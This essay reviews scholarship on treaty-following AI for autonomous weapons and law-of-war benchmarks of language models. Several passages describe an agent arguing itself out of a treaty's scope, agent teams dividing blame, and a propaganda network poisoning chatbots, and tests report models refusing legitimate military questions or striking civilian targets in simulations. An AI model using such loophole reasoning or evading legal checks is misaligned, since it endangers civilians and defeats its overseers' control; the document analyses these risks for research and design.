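The materials an agent consults may also be false. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a network of websites that produced up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A state could similarly try to plant false evidence about how states apply a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could rely only on authenticated records, which would require the parties to agree on who authenticates them.

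### Special rules and a tribunal

States can give a term a special meaning under Article 31(4) or agree on interpretation rules that differ from the defaults. Because agents can process very long documents, Maas and Olasunkanmi imagine treaties far more detailed than today's, which could set separate obligations for particular military bases and include rules that take effect only if a certain technology appears. The parties might also agree that "practice" refers mainly to the decisions of other treaty-following agents, so that the agents' readings converge.

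For the truck case, such a treaty could list the gestures that count as surrender and specify whether they still count when the person making them is holding a rifle. It could extend the proportionality rule to people hors de combat. It could also define when several strikes form one attack, so that a planner could not increase the truck's value simply by calling it part of a convoy.

No text can cover every case, so Maas and Olasunkanmi would let the parties set up a tribunal or other arbitral body to interpret the treaty. It could rule on past incidents and, in advance, on hypothetical cases. Suppose it rules that a strike on one ammunition truck is unlawful if three civilians are expected to die. The drone could then refuse such a strike without deciding for itself what "excessive" means. If the next case involved two expected deaths and a fuel truck, the drone would have to extrapolate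 from the ruling. With enough rulings, it would have much firmer guidance than the Vienna Convention provides.

This seems the most promising part of the proposal for the law of war, because people authorised by the parties would make the value judgement before the battle. It is also the part that depends most on political agreement. States that have avoided putting a number on "excessive" may be just as reluctant to let a tribunal do it case by case. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the disputes over the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body as a warning about poor design. They also acknowledge that states may leave a treaty if its tribunal moves too far from what they intended.

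### The agent that decides it is not bound

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe how an agent that is good at legal argument might escape the treaty. It could argue that it is not a subject of international law and could not have signed the treaty, and that international law does not clearly treat it as acting on behalf of the state that did. It could add that its makers aligned it with the treaty and not with any national law that implements the treaty. It might then conclude that nothing in the treaty binds it, just as a private company can say that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes duties only on states.

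The simplest fix is a treaty clause that specifies which AI agents the treaty covers, either by model family or by individual registration. A more thorough fix would clarify the law so that an agent's conduct counts as the conduct of its state. Maas and Olasunkanmi prefer to do this under the existing rules on state responsibility. They reject international legal personality for agents because a separate legal identity would weaken the link between an agent and the state bound by the treaty.

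An agent could use the loophole only if it checked whether the treaty binds the agent itself. Engineers could instead train it to check whether an action would violate the treaty's terms if its state took that action, because the answer is the same whatever the agent's legal status. They could not be sure, however, that the agent would never consider whether it was bound. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that companies already train models on principles drawn from documents as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, whatever their legal status.

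An agent could also use the Protocol to argue that the planning duties in Article 57 do not apply to it. It could borrow Wood's view of who is bound by distinction and say that the commander decided on this attack by launching the drone. Wood makes this argument to hold commanders responsible, but an agent could use it as an excuse not to verify the target.

Teams of agents create a similar risk. One agent might identify the truck, another estimate the deaths, and a third release the weapon. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that each could classify its own step as lawful and attribute the illegal result to the others. The designers would have to assign one agent to check the whole attack.

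### When the treaty is the Geneva Conventions

Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following AI could eventually keep military systems within the law of war, but they focus on new treaties written for AI and leave existing obligations to future work. They reason that if the idea fails with treaties designed for it, it will probably fail elsewhere, and that success with those treaties would be useful even if it went no further. But for several reasons, the idea could work with new treaties and still fail with the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols.

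To apply the law of war, an agent has to establish facts that are harder to check than its own actions. A new treaty might forbid agents to copy themselves or to hide messages in ordinary text. An agent is relatively well placed to know whether it is doing either, because it does them itself, on a computer. Under the law of war, it may have to know whether a man near a truck is surrendering, and for this it depends on camera software as much as a hard-coded drone does.

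States would also have to use the text as it stands. They could negotiate a long, precise treaty for AI, but Maas and Olasunkanmi say existing treaties cannot, or should not, be adapted for machines. The Protocol's Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish versions are equally authentic, so an agent may have to compare them. The Protocol provides for a commission to establish facts, but not for a court to tell agents what "excessive" means. The parties could create one, but Maas and Olasunkanmi expect that adding a new interpreter to an old treaty would be difficult.

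Different states would also need different versions. Maas and Olasunkanmi say that reservations need not be a problem if each agent can identify which provisions apply to its state. But an American agent would have to work from custom, which has no official text. In work that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, Deeks and Duncan Hollis, another legal scholar, found that language models could describe the correct method for identifying custom but did not use it. The models relied on sources such as reports by non-profit organisations instead of evidence of what states do and what they believe the law requires.

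Without ratifying the Protocol, the United States could instead have its agents follow it. The agents would then follow rules that their state has chosen but does not regard as fully binding. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss a similar arrangement, in which states sign a non-binding document and their agents treat it as law. This could work technically, but a state that has made no binding promise can more easily change the text its agents follow.

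An agent that only refuses actions cannot fulfil the whole law of war. It can refuse to attack until someone has verified the target. But the Geneva Conventions also require parties to search for and care for the wounded, and an agent that only refuses will not start a search its principal never ordered. Maas and Olasunkanmi allow for treaties that compel agents to act as well as restrain them, though their checking procedure only refuses or permits actions.

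Finally, inspections depend on cooperation. Rivals at peace may agree to inspections of each other's data centres, but states at war are unlikely to let each other examine the software in their drones. Yet the people who most need assurance that a drone will spare them are on the enemy's side. A neutral body could inspect the drones before a war, but it could not easily check later updates.

### Objections from the Cambridge workshop

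More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports their discussions without claiming a consensus and includes a short case study on the law of war.

The case study notes that the law of war mainly regulates how people use weapons, not how engineers design them. In 1996, for example, the International Court of Justice judged the legality of nuclear weapons mostly by the circumstances of their use. Exceptions include biological weapons, which nobody can direct only at fighters, and the requirement that states review new weapons before deploying them. Law-following AI, by contrast, regulates design. Lawfare concludes that this approach fits best where restrictions on use cannot ensure compliance, and that this may be true of AI agents because they can be opaque, repeat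 their errors systematically and act with little supervision. If so, the case for a treaty-reading drone is strongest on long missions in cities, where commanders are least able to foresee what will happen.

The case study also warns that an overcautious weapon could refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger the soldiers who rely on it. It quotes a German statement that no abstract calculation of military advantage is possible. This objection applies more to formulas than to agents that read a treaty, although the agent in the truck case would still need some way to weigh the military advantage of destroying the truck against the harm to the residents.

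Some participants raised the problem of perfect enforcement. People who approve of speed limits often object to cameras that catch every driver, and automation may give rules effects that their drafters never intended. The objection seems weaker for the law of war, because few people want armies to have leeway to attack civilians, and the Protocol already allows for the difficulties of battle with words such as "feasible" and "excessive". The objection is stronger against a machine that always gives such words their strictest reading.

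Workshop participants also asked whether a law-following agent should read texts literally or according to their purpose. The answer can matter a great deal, as the example of the surrendering soldier in the blast shows. A human lawyer can leave the question open until a case comes up, but the agent's designer settles it for every drone at once, even if only by default.

Courts judge many decisions by what a reasonable person would do, so the participants also discussed whether machines could apply that standard. In a study by the law professor Yonathan Arbel, described in Lawfare, both people and language models judging negligence gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. The models' agreement with ordinary people is encouraging in some ways, but an agent that judges military precautions by how common they are will tend to excuse whatever armies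 already do.

Other objections concerned the legal status of agents. Some participants feared that giving duties to machines would distract attention from their developers. O'Keefe and colleagues had already argued that developers and principals should have a duty to make sure their agents follow the law. Others thought it unworkable to give agents duties without some rights, such as a right to counsel or to appeal, and Lawfare says this "seems correct". Treaty-following AI avoids both objections by leaving all duties with states.

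### Putting the legal check outside the agent

Both law-following and treaty-following AI rely on the agent to judge its own actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a system that would surround the agent with legal controls. The paper defines AI agents broadly enough to include autonomous weapons.

The proposed architecture mainly addresses a "legal attribution gap". Existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what legal authority it acted. The architecture would register each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person. A "smart legal instrument", cryptographically linked to the AI system, would govern what it may do, and software would evaluate the instrument while the agent operates.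 The instrument can include a "legal context clause", which brings in the legislation, regulations and court decisions in force at the time of each act.

In the truck example, registration would identify who answers for the drone, and the clause would take account of a change in the law made the day before. The registered person would remain responsible even if the agent argued that it had no legal status. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a similar design, in which a certified server applies the treaty's limits from outside the agent. The two approaches could also be combined, with the agent reading the treaty and an external instrument checking the result.

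The same vague words are also a problem for the external check. The software that evaluates the instrument would need a formula for "excessive", a language model's reading of it, or a person to ask. The clause covers legislation, regulations and court decisions, so a treaty would probably have to be included through national law, and a state that had not adopted the Protocol could leave it out.

Blycha and colleagues argue that rules written only by the organisation that deploys an agent can limit which resources the agent can access, but cannot give it the authority to act. A company's agent can get that authority from a legislature and courts outside the company. But an army's own government makes the national law, and might also run the registry and write the drone's instrument.

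## How well language models follow the law of war in tests

A treaty-following drone needs a model that knows what the law requires, refuses orders that break it, and keeps acting lawfully through a long task even when nobody points out violations. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Since 2025, researchers have run tests relevant to each ability on general-purpose models, but nobody appears to have published a test of a complete treaty-following agent in a military setting.

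### Refusing plainly unlawful requests

Willingness to refuse is the easiest of the three to measure. For *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 prompts requesting help in breaking customary IHL, based on the 161 rules in the ICRC's study. One is a question about how best to terrorise a local population into submission, and another is about which weapons do the most damage regardless of harm to civilians. They gave each prompt once to each of eight models from late 2024 and early 2025. Three language models then voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

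Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 98.8 per cent. Mistral Large had the lowest refusal rate, 88.8 per cent, and answered 36 prompts. Mavi and colleagues also found weaknesses when prompts were more complex and used technical language or asked for code.

Newer models have replaced all eight, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. A more lasting limitation is that the wording of the prompts makes the illegality obvious. A model can refuse to help terrorise civilians without any knowledge of the Protocol, whereas the commander in the truck case would only order the drone to destroy an ammunition truck, and the drone would have to detect the legal problem by itself.

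Mavi and colleagues also recorded whether a refusal came with a reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused and gave a reason for 80 per cent of the prompts, but OpenAI's o3-mini did so for only 8 per cent. When the researchers added a standing instruction that listed acts forbidden by IHL and human rights law, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 25 to 98 per cent. The judges checked only that a reason was there, not that it was legally correct. The paper's own example of a good refusal wrongly cites Article 35 of the Protocol against the use of incendiary weapons on civilians. Article 35 prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and does not mention incendiary weapons, which have a separate protocol under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

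*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) treats these refusal rates as encouraging evidence that law-following AI is feasible, but calls the models' ability to follow the law fragile. The rates are weak evidence for the apology test. The models refused requests from strangers because the companies that trained them wanted them to. A state that trains its own model, or pays a company to do it, can choose which requests the model refuses.

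### Refusing lawful requests as well

A model that refused everything would score 100 per cent on those 322 prompts. A tester also has to ask about lawful military work to find out whether a model is responding to the law or only to violent subject matter.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models refuse soldiers' legitimate questions. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for armed forces, and they argue that such models should never refuse these questions. US Army veterans, one with twenty years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions for the test, choosing ones that soldiers would realistically and often ask but that a model was likely to refuse.

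Of 31 general-purpose models, 28 answered fewer than half of the questions. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 67 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered 39 per cent and GPT-5.2 answered 4 per cent. These figures overstate how often models refuse military questions in general, because the veterans picked questions that would provoke refusals. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in the result. It keeps the questions private, so outsiders cannot check that all of them were legitimate.

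Even so, the results suggest that many refusals have little to do with the law of war. An armed force would probably not deploy an agent that refuses nineteen out of twenty legitimate requests, so a model this cautious would fail the utopia test. Training could remove the refusals, but if it removed all of them, the agent would do whatever the deploying state wanted and fail the apology test. To pass both tests, a model must be able to distinguish lawful orders from equally violent unlawful ones. Neither of these experiments gave the same model matched pairs of such orders and scored both answers.

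### Choosing targets in a simulated war

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured models' conduct over a longer task. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, every country chose up to three actions from 30 options, including diplomacy, cyber operations and air strikes. Five possible targets were military, such as an airbase; five had both civilian and military uses, such as a port; and five were civilian, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, divided equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

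Meta's Llama 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Google's Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. The setting made little difference to these rates. Llama averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5, and Gemini 0.9.

Six countries with three actions each over 14 turns can take 252 actions, so civilian strikes were a small share of what the models did. But they were concentrated in some of the simulations. Dividing the averages by the share of simulations with a breach gives about five civilian strikes in each simulation that had any. If the strikes had occurred independently, nearly all of Llama's simulations would have contained at least one. A model's first civilian strike seems to have made further ones more likely, perhaps because the countries retaliated against each other or because the models copied earlier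 strikes described in the summary they received each turn. Tests made of single questions could not detect this pattern.

The strikes also became more harmful. Drinkall used past attacks to assign each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the chosen targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

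GPT-4o, which was tested in both experiments, refused almost every unlawful request from Mavi and colleagues but struck civilian targets in a third of Drinkall's simulations. The list of actions identified the hospital as civilian, so the model did not have to recognise it from a blurred image. The most likely explanation is that the prompts in the first experiment looked like requests for help with an atrocity, while striking the hospital was one of thirty possible moves in a crisis. A model may also be less restrained in a simulation than in a real war, so the frequency of these strikes is not a forecast of what it would do with real weapons.

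IHL binds people, not software, so Drinkall does not claim that the models broke the law. The 15 to 17 strikes on dual-use targets in an average simulation may have been lawful, since a port that serves a navy can be a military objective. Two of the three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave better. Drinkall's results are still useful, mainly because they show that refusing an unlawful request does not guarantee lawful conduct.

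### Planning attacks in cases from past wars

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. The scenarios contain legal difficulties such as human shields, cultural sites, and military targets next to protected buildings. Each model recommended a course of action for every scenario. Three language models then graded these plans using checklists that military lawyers had drawn up from the relevant law.

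In the table, "refused" is the share of scenarios that a model declined to answer, "noticed" is the share of legal constraints that it explicitly mentioned, and "complied" is the share that its plans respected.

| Model | Refused (%) | Noticed (%) | Complied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1 | 90.4 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3 | 82.5 | 85.0 |
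| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4 | 78.3 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1 | 70.1 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7 | 30.2 | 38.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5 | 28.7 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |

Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27 per cent. The best models mostly erred on fine questions of proportionality, whereas the small ones sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Li and colleagues conclude that models usually break the law because they fail to notice it. Their evidence is that the models that mention more constraints also respect more of them. Their conclusion is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if stronger models were better at everything.

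Li and colleagues also describe refusals as "completely decoupled" from compliance, but in their own figures the models that refuse more tend to comply more, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across the nine models. The claim holds only at the top of the table, where GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and still complied less in the scenarios it answered. The subjects of the refusals are better evidence for the claim. The three commercial models at the top refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region. Political sensitivity explains this difference better than law does, since the violence in the two sets of scenarios was comparable.

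A drone that loses its radio link has to rely on a model it carries, and in these tests the three small models that could work this way were the least able to follow the law. Li and colleagues ran them on a laptop, first at ordinary precision and then compressed, with each numerical parameter stored in 4 bits rather than 16. Compression reduced Llama 3.2's compliance from 31 to 7.5 per cent, and Qwen3.5-4B's from 38.5 to 14.5 per cent. Even compressed, the models took 17 to 20 seconds on average to reach a decision, when the test allowed five.

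Treaty-following agents are supposed to reason through the law before they act. In the five models with a reasoning mode, using it raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 94.5 per cent compliance. But reasoning may also make a model more cautious about lawful work. In FitzGerald and colleagues' test, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58 per cent of the soldiers' questions without reasoning and 17 per cent with it.

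Li and colleagues also removed or contradicted part of the information in the scenarios, as would happen in a real battle. With 40 per cent of the facts contradicted, Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. When reports conflicted, models tended to pick one and ignore the other instead of becoming more careful. The published results for this part cover only tactics, so they don't show whether legal compliance falls as well. Someone designing a system to presume civilian status in cases of doubt would need to know this.

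These figures warrant caution despite their apparent precision. Three of the tested models also served as judges, so they graded their own plans. *WARBENCH* dates all its tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March. This may be a slip, but it is a reason to wait for someone else to repeat the experiment. The scenarios are also deliberately difficult, so a score of 92 per cent does not mean that 8 per cent of a model's ordinary plans would be unlawful.

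### Judging whether a plan is lawful

A treaty-following agent has to assess its own plan before carrying it out. An appendix to *WARBENCH* tests a very similar task on a small scale, which Li and colleagues did to check their judges. Five models assessed plans in 27 scenarios, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of human experts. With the lawyers' checklists, the models agreed with the experts in 89 per cent of cases on average, compared with 71 per cent when the models had to rely on their own legal judgement.

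The published error rates imply that 13 of the 27 plans were lawful and 14 were not. Without a checklist, each model wrongly flagged two or three lawful plans and missed four to six unlawful ones. An agent with this record would be a poor safeguard because it would let through roughly a third of the violations it examined. The sample is too small to rank the models, but the checklists made a large and consistent difference.

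This result complicates the case for letting an agent interpret the treaty on its own. The models did best when lawyers had already broken proportionality into specific items, and treaty-following AI was supposed to make much of that work unnecessary. A model that matches the experts has also learned only how those experts interpret "excessive".

An agent acting for a state outside the Protocol would also have to identify customary law. In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) used language models to find out whether particular expectations about behaviour had become custom. They also tested whether the models could identify persistent objectors, which are states exempt from a customary rule because they consistently opposed it as it formed. An American agent would need to know whether the United States qualifies as one for each rule the country may have objected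 to. According to Maas and Olasunkanmi, who cite this work, the models could describe the correct method but did not use it. A model that can explain how custom forms might therefore still give an army the wrong rule.

The case study tests an agent's legal research, not whether it would refuse an unlawful order or follow the law in battle. An agent that researches the law well may not act on what it finds, and one that behaves well in easy cases may not understand hard ones. Researchers have built broader tests for other areas of law, including LEXam (2025), which draws on 340 law exams, and a pilot for human rights law, *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026). There seems to be no comparably broad test for the law of war.

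### Models sold to armed forces

In November 2024 the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for national security work. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* page describes the training material as military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and policies that reflect the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. The company says this training enables the model to give "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses".

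That claim is about what went into the model, and training on IHL texts might teach a model to recite the rules without making it more willing to apply them against its user. Scale's staff also had a different aim. One told DefenseScoop (2024) that they had needed to minimise refusals, because an officer who is told "You should seek a diplomatic solution" will slam the laptop shut. This is a fair complaint about a planning exercise, but a law-following agent has to demonstrate that it will refuse, and reducing refusals works against that unless somebody checks which ones remain.

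Most of the available tests come from the companies that sell the models. According to Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, the company evaluates its defence models on benchmarks it created. In a press release, Scale AI also announced a partnership with the Pentagon's AI office to develop the framework for testing language models across the Defense Department. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company is doing this work carefully.

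When The Intercept (2024) asked Scale about an advertisement in which Defense Llama gave advice on how to blow up a building, Scale replied that its marketing was not intended to represent accurately what the product can do. No independent test of Defense Llama on IHL appears to have been published. Drinkall's results for Llama 3.1, a closely related model, are not a substitute, because Scale's additional training could have made Defense Llama more or less likely to choose civilian targets.

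### What nobody has tested

Armed forces are already using language models without better evidence that the models follow the law of war. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) write in *Testing the Limits* that the United States used language models to identify and prioritise targets in its war with Iran, as part of a larger set of AI systems that the United States credits with generating about 1,000 targets a day. Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a scholar of international law, report that the tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

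Their main objection is that the tests examine a model alone. In a decision-support system, a person is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, so the outcome depends on the interface, the chain of command and the time available. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target in Gaza. An experiment could compare how many unlawful recommendations an officer notices in 20 seconds and in ten minutes, but none of the studies of language models and IHL described here included a human operator. The Pentagon has reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this, and that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate.

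No experiment corresponds to the apology test either. In Mavi and colleagues' study, the requests came from an anonymous user. Drinkall's models chose civilian targets without anyone ordering them to, and Li and colleagues asked for advice. None of these experiments had a government order its own agent to carry out an attack that the agent had already recognised as unlawful, and then insist. An agent might refuse at first but give way when the government supplies a legal argument, claims an emergency, or keeps repeating the order.

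Tests have also provided little evidence about how models treat fighters who are hors de combat. A realistic test of the truck case would give the agent camera footage instead of a written description, and would vary one fact at a time, such as whether the man lowers his rifle or how many of the ten residents have left the house. It would include versions in which the strike is lawful, to see whether the agent goes ahead. Running each version many times would show whether the agent decides consistently. Running the test on two states' agents with the same treaty text would show whether they agree, and without that comparison neither state knows whether the other's drone would hold its fire in the same situation.

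## Whether full compliance with the law would be enough

Suppose engineers solve all these problems and build a drone that never breaks the law of war. Some scholars would still object to using it, because the law allows killings that a decent person might refuse to carry out.

Imagine the driver of the ammunition truck has walked to a stream, well away from the house, to bathe. The drone has watched him take off his uniform, so there is no doubt he is a soldier. He is not surrendering, wounded or sick, so Article 41 does not protect him. There are also no civilians nearby, so the law lets the drone kill him.

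### The naked soldier

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer discusses five soldiers who could have shot an enemy caught off guard like this but chose not to. One of them, George Orwell, saw a half-dressed man in the Spanish Civil War running along the top of a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but he also wrote that "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'" but a fellow creature. Walzer accepts that killing these "naked soldiers" breaks no rule of war. He thinks the refusals matter because each man recognised that his enemy's life was worth as much as his own.

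*Programmed to Obey*, by the legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, uses these stories to argue against autonomous weapons. They assume that machines could follow the law at least as well as people do. Their argument has three premises:

1. The law of war permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but does not oblige them to.
2. Soldiers sometimes hold their fire when the law would let them kill.
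3. A machine programmed to use all the force the law permits would never hold its fire in those cases.

An army that replaced its soldiers with such machines would therefore kill people the soldiers would have spared. In a shorter account of the argument, Shany and Shereshevsky describe the law as a ceiling on the harm armies may do, and the harm they actually do as a floor below it. They think this gap is essential to making war more humane, and that these machines would close it.

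They also make an argument from human dignity that does not depend on how many people die. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they hold that a dignified life requires people to partly shape their own lives. A soldier who can refuse to shoot keeps some of this control even in battle, and an enemy in his sights can hope that he will refuse. With an autonomous drone, they argue, neither the person who launched it nor the man in the stream can reasonably believe that the man might be spared.

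Few dispute the premise about permission. The Protocol imposes no duty to attack anyone, although a soldier's own army may punish him for disobeying a lawful order. In 2009 the ICRC tried to derive a duty to use the least harmful means, even against lawful targets, from general principles. That duty might have required soldiers to capture the driver if they could. Key states and commentators largely rejected it, so the law still lets the attacking side choose whether to spare him.

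There is less evidence for the premise that soldiers hold back. The stories show that some do but not how often, which probably depends on which soldiers the machine replaces. Orwell was about a hundred yards from the running man and could see him holding up his trousers, but a gunner shelling a map reference would not have seen him at all. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), quotes a drone pilot who compared remote combat to a video game and admitted it could get "a little bloodthirsty". Replacing that pilot with a machine might not remove much restraint.

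### Restraint by program or by order

The premise about machines is the easiest to attack, because engineers do not have to program a weapon to do everything the law permits. They could add a rule against firing on soldiers who are bathing, asleep or undressed. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that such a machine would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that states plan to build one. They also worry that a machine made to imitate human restraint might also imitate human fear, revenge and hatred.

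That worry applies to a model trained to behave like soldiers, but not to an explicit rule about bathing. An explicit rule, however, covers only the cases somebody has thought of, and probably no programmer would have thought of the soldier Orwell saw holding up his trousers. A language model might recognise such a case without a rule, but a treaty-following agent would not act on that recognition. If a commander ordered it to shoot the driver, nothing in the Protocol would forbid the order.

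Shany and Shereshevsky are less willing to give up the dignity argument, since programmed restraint would also follow a script. Yet they say that a soldier's choice to spare someone matters even if it is a whim. Suppose the drone used a random number to spare one lawful target in ten. The driver could then hope to live, and nobody could know the outcome in advance, but hardly anyone would say that the drone had respected his dignity. So it must matter that a person chooses, and perhaps also that this person sees the driver as a fellow human being, rather than that the outcome is unpredictable. That brings the argument close to an appeal to compassion, which they wanted to avoid.

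Commanders can also restrain a machine by giving it stricter rules of engagement than the law requires. Arkin's governor would not have attacked the driver unless one of its orders required it to. The American decision not to bomb the funeral that Arkin later simulated suggests that restraint can come from someone other than the person firing the weapon.

This reply also denies that a machine must use all the force the law permits. *Programmed to Obey* does not answer the reply directly, though it says that the choice to spare a target belongs to the soldier "and others in the chain of command", which suggests that a commander's restraint counts. But it defines meaningful human control as the ability to intervene while the weapon is engaging its target, so an order given the day before would come too early to count. Such an order could save as many lives as a soldier's refusal, perhaps more,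 because every drone would follow it, but it would leave no one free to decide about this driver once he was in view.

Restraint that goes beyond the law is also harder to secure than compliance with the law. A drone that spares the driver under orders is doing what the deploying state wants and will stop if the orders change, so sparing him does not help it pass the apology test. If its makers built it to spare him against orders, they would be imposing a limit that the state did not accept when it accepted the law of war. The drone would then fail the utopia test unless the state had agreed to that limit separately.

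### When discretion turns cruel

People who are free to show mercy can also be cruel. Heller argues that anyone who counts soldiers' acts of compassion must also count the times they fail to show it and deliberately kill civilians. He accepts all three premises but denies that machines are therefore worse overall.

Suppose soldiers encounter 100 enemy fighters whom they may lawfully kill. They spare ten of them but unlawfully kill five civilians. Machines that never broke the law but killed whenever it allowed would kill ten more fighters and five fewer civilians. Nobody knows the real figures, and anyone who did would still have to decide how to weigh the fighters' lives against the civilians'.

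Shany and Shereshevsky answer that examples of cruelty do not refute their case, because it rests on the capacity to choose, whatever the motive. This answer protects the dignity argument but not the argument about the floor and the ceiling. Soldiers who commit atrocities exceed the ceiling, and the harm they do may be greater than the harm other soldiers avoid causing by holding back.

They also accept that their objection can be outweighed. If machines could "dramatically out-perform" people and greatly reduce suffering, that might justify using the machines despite the loss of choice. They want a state to make that case before it deploys the weapon, ideally in a weapons review.

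### Lawful killing in an unjust war

The driver's death would at least be an ordinary act of war. In *Handle With Care*, Eggert (2022) objects more broadly that perfect compliance with the law is compatible with "morally wrongful killing on a massive scale".

Eggert's reason is that the law of war gives both sides the same permissions, whichever side is in the right. Soldiers who invade a country unjustly may lawfully kill the soldiers defending it and, within the limits of proportionality, civilians as a side effect. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In her view, no harm is morally proportionate to an unjust goal, and Ukrainian soldiers have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. An army of drones could therefore conquer a country and kill thousands of its defenders without violating the law of war.

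Eggert thinks there are good reasons to give human soldiers these permissions. It is often hard to tell which side has a just cause, and soldiers may have been deceived or forced into fighting. It would be unfair to forbid blameless people from defending their own lives. *Programmed to Obey* adds the practical reason that armies would probably be less willing to obey unequal rules. But a robot cannot be deceived or coerced in the relevant sense, and it has no life to defend. Eggert concludes that the reasons for excusing soldiers do not justify giving machines the same permissions.

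Heller quotes one of her sentences to illustrate the view that only someone who can suffer psychologically may kill. He replies that few soldiers think about the meaning of killing during a firefight, and that the people who program or activate a weapon can suffer too. His reply misses her point, which is about what excuses a killer, not what the killer feels.

Eggert considers a better reply, that the machine is only a weapon and the people who deploy it may be mistaken about the war. She answers that a law suited to human soldiers is not automatically suited to machines. That is true, but some of the soldiers' excuses still apply to the people who deploy machines. A commander who launches a drone may be as deceived about the cause as an infantryman. The excuse of self-defence often doesn't apply, because a drone has no crew who must shoot first to survive. Her argument therefore gives more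 support to a rule against killing soldiers who threaten nobody, such as the driver in the stream, than to a rule that depends on which side is in the right.

A drone that refused to fight for an unjust cause would also need a judgment about whether the war was just, and it is hard to imagine a government deploying weapons that might refuse to fight for it. Eggert herself suspects that separate laws for different weapons would be unworkable. She prefers to give human rights a larger role in armed conflict generally. Until that is feasible, she suggests either banning autonomous attacks on people, as the ICRC also proposes, or allowing machines to use only non-lethal force against them, neither of which requires deciding whose cause is just.

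The law of war also does not regulate the decision to go to war. For Heller, the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they may make it easier for a democratic government to start a war, because fewer of its own people will die if machines replace soldiers. He adds that weapons that kill fewer civilians would strengthen this effect, so better compliance could lead to more wars. But he regards this as an objection to modern warfare in general, since most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

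### Heller and his critics

Heller mainly argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger under control. He argues that psychological research shows real people do none of this reliably, least of all in combat. He expects that machines will eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do, although he is less sure when.

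Two replies to Heller appeared in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, the political theorist Schwarz and the ethicist Renic deny that critics idealise soldiers. They say the law was made by and for flawed people, and they accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo objects to setting humans against machines at all, because armies mostly combine the two. Heller answered all three in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

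### Disagreements about facts

Much of the exchange concerns whether machines will ever comply with the law as well as soldiers do. Heller insists that this is an empirical question and that the answer depends on the kind of fighting. He thinks machines may soon do better than people in the air and at sea, but that in close combat in cities this may take decades or never happen. In his view, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would comply at least as well as soldiers would. If machines never reach that standard, he promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

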